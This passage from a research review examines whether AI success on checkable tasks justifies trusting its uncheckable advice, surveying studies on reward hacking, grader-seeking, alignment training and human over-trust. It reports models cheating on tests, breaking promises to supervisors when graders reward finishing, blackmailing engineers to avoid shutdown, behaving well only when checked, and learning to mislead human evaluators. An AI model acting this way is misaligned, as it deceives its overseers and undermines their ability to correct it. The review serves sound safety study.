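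The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, which consisted of conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Testing it only in conversation would have missed this misbehaviour.

Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour without reducing the cheating, so the cheating itself does not seem to cause the wider misbehaviour.

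Jose and Stastny saw the same spread in their version of the experiment. They also found that models trained on tasks that left no room for cheating misbehaved less than models trained on tasks that allowed it.

A model that learns to cheat on checked tasks does not always misbehave much more elsewhere. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, on programming tasks it could cheat on. It learned to cheat, but became only slightly more likely to take harmful actions in a test of workplace misbehaviour, and extreme misbehaviour stayed near zero. Nobody has established which differences between this experiment and those where misbehaviour spread explain the different results.

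Tests that pass incorrect work can do damage beyond those false passes. A developer who fixes them may also protect the model's behaviour on work that has no tests.

### Serving the user or serving the grader

A model that passes its checks honestly may be trying to do what the user wants, or it may be trying to satisfy whatever grades its work. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about its grader.

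The researchers used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that improved its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could not finish without a restricted tool, and had it promise a supervisor not to use the tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

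| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Without the documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader would reward finishing the task. It could keep its promise, but mostly did so when it believed honesty would score well.

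The researchers could have taken the much simpler approach of describing the grader's preference in the prompt, but models can recognise that as a test. In one such trial, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its answer looked loyal to the users even though it was still trying to satisfy the grader.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions of o3 followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed little when neither of the conflicting parties graded the work. Training gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of Khursheed's model, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points. Kimi K2.5, also trained to cheat, changed far less,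 according to the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

The o3 results come from versions that OpenAI never released, and safety training might have reduced the tendency. The researchers also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model could reason about graders when it writes code, which it has practised a lot under grading, but about the user when it chats.

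If the hospital's AI did aim to satisfy whatever grades its work, its rotas would be excellent, because the checking program gives good rotas high scores. Nobody can confidently predict how it would handle the maternity ward question, which has no grader. It might treat the director as the grader and give the answer she is most likely to approve of.

### Alignment training that carried over

Good behaviour can carry over too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a fault Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. When acting as agents in invented scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of example and measured how often it still did these things.

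| Training examples | Size (millions of tokens, or word fragments) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 | 15% |
| An AI resists and explains its values | 30 | 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 | About 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test. They contained only conversations in which the user faced a dilemma, whereas in the test the AI faced the dilemma itself and had tools to act with. Yet they worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely imitated the test, and the model trained on them did best in a broader behaviour audit. The content of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

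In another experiment, documents about that constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

Leike had argued that simple interventions work well. His main example was that this kind of misbehaviour had fallen to essentially zero starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, after his team added some examples, prompts and training for the network that scores answers. Kutasov and colleagues' account weakens this example, because Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude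 Opus 4.5, which had the broader kind of training. Its low score on the blackmail test had made it look safer than it was. Opus 4.5 is a better example for Leike because it did well both on the test and in the unfamiliar situations.

Chen and colleagues report that the best methods from their AI agents also worked in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

All these results concern misbehaviour that a judge can recognise, such as blackmail, so the researchers could tell that the training had carried over. They couldn't have run the same experiment on a slight bias in strategic advice, because they had no reliable way to measure it.

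Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Khursheed and colleagues tested a similar case. Before the training that rewarded cheating, they taught some copies of gpt-oss-20b a constitution that included a rule never to game an evaluation, but those copies still learned to cheat on programming tasks. They then mixed in questions about the constitution, some of them about gaming a measure, to reward the rule during the same training. This made no difference to the cheating on programming tasks.

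Although the rule failed in code, it held to some extent in writing. On short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note that scores a point for every phrase like "grateful", these copies gamed the score about half as often as a copy given the cheating training but not the constitution training. These were small models in an artificial setting, with one round of constitution training for each version of the rules.

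The same study also rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The copies that had learned the constitution gave in more slowly but ended up answering about as often as the model without it. They reasoned that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The other model did this 34% of the time. The copies could still cite their principles, so someone who only asked about those principles might have been reassured.

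Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since most of what they tried first also worked narrowly or hardly at all. They found the better methods by testing many on situations unlike the training, which requires a test that somebody can mark.

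### A model that behaves well only when checked

The director's confidence in the AI should depend on what besides honesty could have produced its clean record. Say that before the AI started work, she gave a 60% chance that it was honest, a 20% chance that it would cheat on 1% of all tasks, checked or not, and a 20% chance that it would behave well only on checked tasks. It then completes 500 rotas, and the check, which would have caught any cheating, finds none. She can now use Bayes' rule to update her probabilities.

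| Kind of AI | Probability before | Chance of 500 clean rotas | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest on all tasks | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| Cheats on 1% of all tasks | 20% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Behaves well only when checked | 20% | 100% | 25% |

She can now almost rule out an AI that cheats now and then regardless of checks, which is a good reason to keep using the AI for rotas with the checking program in place. But the chance that the AI behaves well only when checked has risen slightly, from 20% to 25%, because such an AI would have produced the same record as an honest one. Another 5,000 clean rotas would leave it at 25%. The initial 20% was a guess, and she can't use the record to tell whether it was too high or too low relative to the chance that the AI is honest.

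An AI can fall into the third row without plotting anything, because models can learn different things from the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended principles they had been trained on beforehand.

To learn more, the director would need tests on which an honest AI and one that behaves well only when checked would behave differently. She could secretly check tasks that the AI has reason to think nobody will check. This works for rotas, but an AI could easily tell a rota from a question about closing a ward, and could behave differently on each. She could also ask it about closures elsewhere whose results she knows and the AI doesn't. Good answers would be better evidence than any number of good rotas, though an AI that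 suspected a test might take more care than usual.

Reading the AI's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This is partly why his team is working on ways to monitor what happens inside a model.

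Højmark and colleagues' method tests for this kind of difference directly, but it requires retraining copies of the model on invented documents. A hospital that buys access to an AI would depend on the developer to do this and publish the result. The developer would also have to choose a test task where it can recognise bad behaviour, such as a broken promise, and judge how far the result applies to advice on a maternity ward.

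## Whether people over-trust AI after seeing it succeed on checkable tasks

The hospital's director has watched an AI produce good rotas for a year, and she has read that similar systems prove famous theorems. Both facts give her some reason to take the AI's advice about the maternity ward more seriously. But she may trust the advice more than they justify, and not find out because she can't check it.

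Some rise in her confidence may be reasonable. If AI systems with a record like this one give sound advice on closures 60% of the time, and systems without one do so 55% of the time, learning about the record should raise her confidence by 5 points. A rise from 55% to 80% would be 20 points too large, and she would trust the AI too much. A rise from 30% to 50% would also be too large, but she would still trust the AI too little. An experiment on over-trust therefore has to measure both how much people's confidence changes and where it ends up.

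### Why the inference works better for people

Judging people this way often works. Someone who can do difficult mathematics can usually follow a long argument and read a budget. A human adviser also has a reputation to protect, so a good record in one area is some evidence of care in another.

Both reasons are weaker for AI. A model may be good at mathematics because it was trained heavily on problems that a program can mark, so this skill is weaker evidence of other skills. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but mainly against failures that customers notice. If the AI gives bad advice about a ward, people might never trace the effects back to it.

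People nevertheless seem to expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Each participant also estimated how well an AI or another person had done. The researchers had matched the AI systems and the people to have similar scores on each topic.

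Without feedback, participants thought the AI had answered 3.0 more questions out of 12 correctly than they had themselves, and that another person had answered 0.8 more. Other participants saw the true scores after each of 16 sets of questions. They still expected an AI's scores on four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real patterns were similar for both.

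### What people infer from one success

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how far people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

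For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all. This counts against the idea that any success makes people trust an AI with everything. But when people did generalise, they could be badly wrong. After seeing the model Llama 2 correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality, some became more confident that it could say which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking away a child's games, but it got that question wrong.

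Vafa and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate people's expectations of eight AI models, then scored how well those expectations matched the models' results. GPT-4 scored best when trusting a wrong answer counted the same as doubting a right one, but worst when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much. The researchers concluded that larger models can create false confidence, but the difference was tiny. With the 99-to-1 weighting, the score is roughly how much people doubted wrong answers, and it was 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca, a much smaller model. All eight models are long out of date.

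In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results on school mathematics problems raised their estimates more after it solved a problem that humans find hard, even though its success was unrelated to how difficult people found the problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could likewise impress people more than an ordinary success because it is so hard for humans.

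In another of their experiments, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to an AI or a human, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had just under 60 people, and the researchers had picked success rates that made people likely to use the AI for everything, so the percentages don't show how common this mistake is elsewhere.

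*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the study closest to the director's situation. In it, 240 people worked with one simulated AI on three tasks in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial and then estimated the AI's chance of being right on the next one.

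People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. At that rate, someone who finished a task thinking the AI was right 90% of the time would start the next about 18 points higher than someone who finished thinking it was right 30% of the time. Part of this could be because some people are generally more optimistic about AI. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting estimates when the analysis left out their earlier estimates.

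Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over from one task to the next as irrational, which is too strict, because an AI's performance on one task is usually some evidence about the next. The experiment can't show how much carry-over would have been reasonable. All three tasks also had known answers, so it didn't test carry-over to tasks without them.

### Accepting wrong advice

When an AI is wrong, people who use it can do worse than people who work alone. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. On 18 realistic tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it did not suit GPT-4, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach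 the right answer.

Today's models might well solve that problem. Different consultants also did the two kinds of work, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing GPT-4 succeed made people trust it when it failed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from an AI. To build trust, the study made the first ten suggestions correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

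| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column includes cases where a correct suggestion helped, so the table overstates the harm compared with reading the mammograms unaided. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so their effect can't be measured separately. Those ten were also successes at the same task as the later suggestions, not a different one.

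Experts in another study were much harder to mislead. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they first judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Answering before seeing the AI's estimate may protect people from being misled, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

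People also seem to over-rely on AI more when checking takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. News of a famous proof could improve people's attitudes to AI and so make them less careful with its advice on unrelated matters, but the experiment didn't test this.

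### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers train models in open-ended skills using human approval, which rewards convincing answers. Correct answers are often convincing, but a model can also learn to make wrong ones sound better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers to programming problems and questions about long passages. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of its answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

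An increase of that size matters a great deal to someone relying on the answers. If an AI is right half the time, and a user accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, two thirds of the accepted answers are right. If training raises the share of wrong answers the user accepts from 40% to 64%, only 56% of the accepted answers are right, although the AI is as accurate as before.

A programmer who doubts an answer can run more tests, but the director might miss a convincing mistake in advice about the ward even after checking it as thoroughly as possible.

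There is little newer evidence on this. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes doctors more likely to accept an AI's mistakes, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. In trials, AI research agents have overstated their results in reports, but the trials did not measure how many readers would have believed them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that an AI's explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

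### High scores and consistent performance

A user who sees an AI succeed once may assume that it will succeed every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 18 models. They wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the five, fell from 91% to 63%.

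If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. In most groups where a leading model made mistakes, they were all on one of the four questions. A user who tried one of the other three would see only right answers.

The models also struggled with different tasks than people did. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy. Someone who assumes, as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants did, that AI finds the same things hard as people do would often trust it on the wrong questions.

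The exam doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individuals got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did, and nobody tested whether they would do so consistently.

### When people trust AI too little, or learn where it fails

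Errors can make people distrust a good system. In Vafa and colleagues' data, people were more likely to change their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some useless answers from an otherwise accurate parenting chatbot. Some answers were on a related subject, such as where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones.

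People sometimes trust an AI more for some tasks than for others. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, found that they trusted it more for coding than for solving problems or finding references. Their trust in its coding had almost no correlation with their overall trust in it (0.09, where 1 is a perfect match). If success at code strongly raised trust in everything else, the correlation should have been higher. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who used an AI agent trusted it least with drafting emails and wanted much more say over that task than over the others. These small or one-off studies relied on what students said and didn't measure whether they accepted bad advice.

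Experience can also correct people's expectations quickly. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers, each with a confidence score, and asked them to guess whether each answer was right. People whose AI was systematically overconfident guessed correctly 55% of the time at first and 87% by the end of 50 trials. But in another group, whose AI was more often right when it was less confident, 44% of people never learned to use the score properly.

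The participants learned because they found out immediately whether each answer was right. Even with feedback, people in the trivia experiment misjudged the AI's strengths after 16 sets of questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses slowly when there are many kinds of task and its reliability varies sharply between them. The director would learn even more slowly because she gets almost no feedback on advice about closures.

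### An experiment that would test the whole claim

None of these studies tests whether seeing an AI succeed at mathematics and code makes people trust its uncheckable advice more than they should. Biswas and colleagues come closest, but people could check all the work in their experiment.

A better experiment would randomly choose who sees an AI solve difficult mathematics and programming problems. All participants would then get the AI's advice on the same decisions, such as whether to close particular hospital wards. The researchers would use past decisions whose results they knew and the participants didn't, and would make some of the advice bad. They would compare how often the two groups accepted good and bad advice. Giving some participants a human adviser with the same record would show whether people generalise more from AI than from a person.

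If 40% of people who hadn't seen the AI's successes accepted a piece of bad advice, about 390 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% among those who had.

It would be harder to find out how much extra trust is justified. To judge whether people had overreacted, the researchers would have to test many AI systems on both kinds of work and measure how much better the advice is from systems that do well at mathematics and code. They could also tell some participants how developers train these skills, and see whether those participants accept less bad advice without rejecting more good advice.
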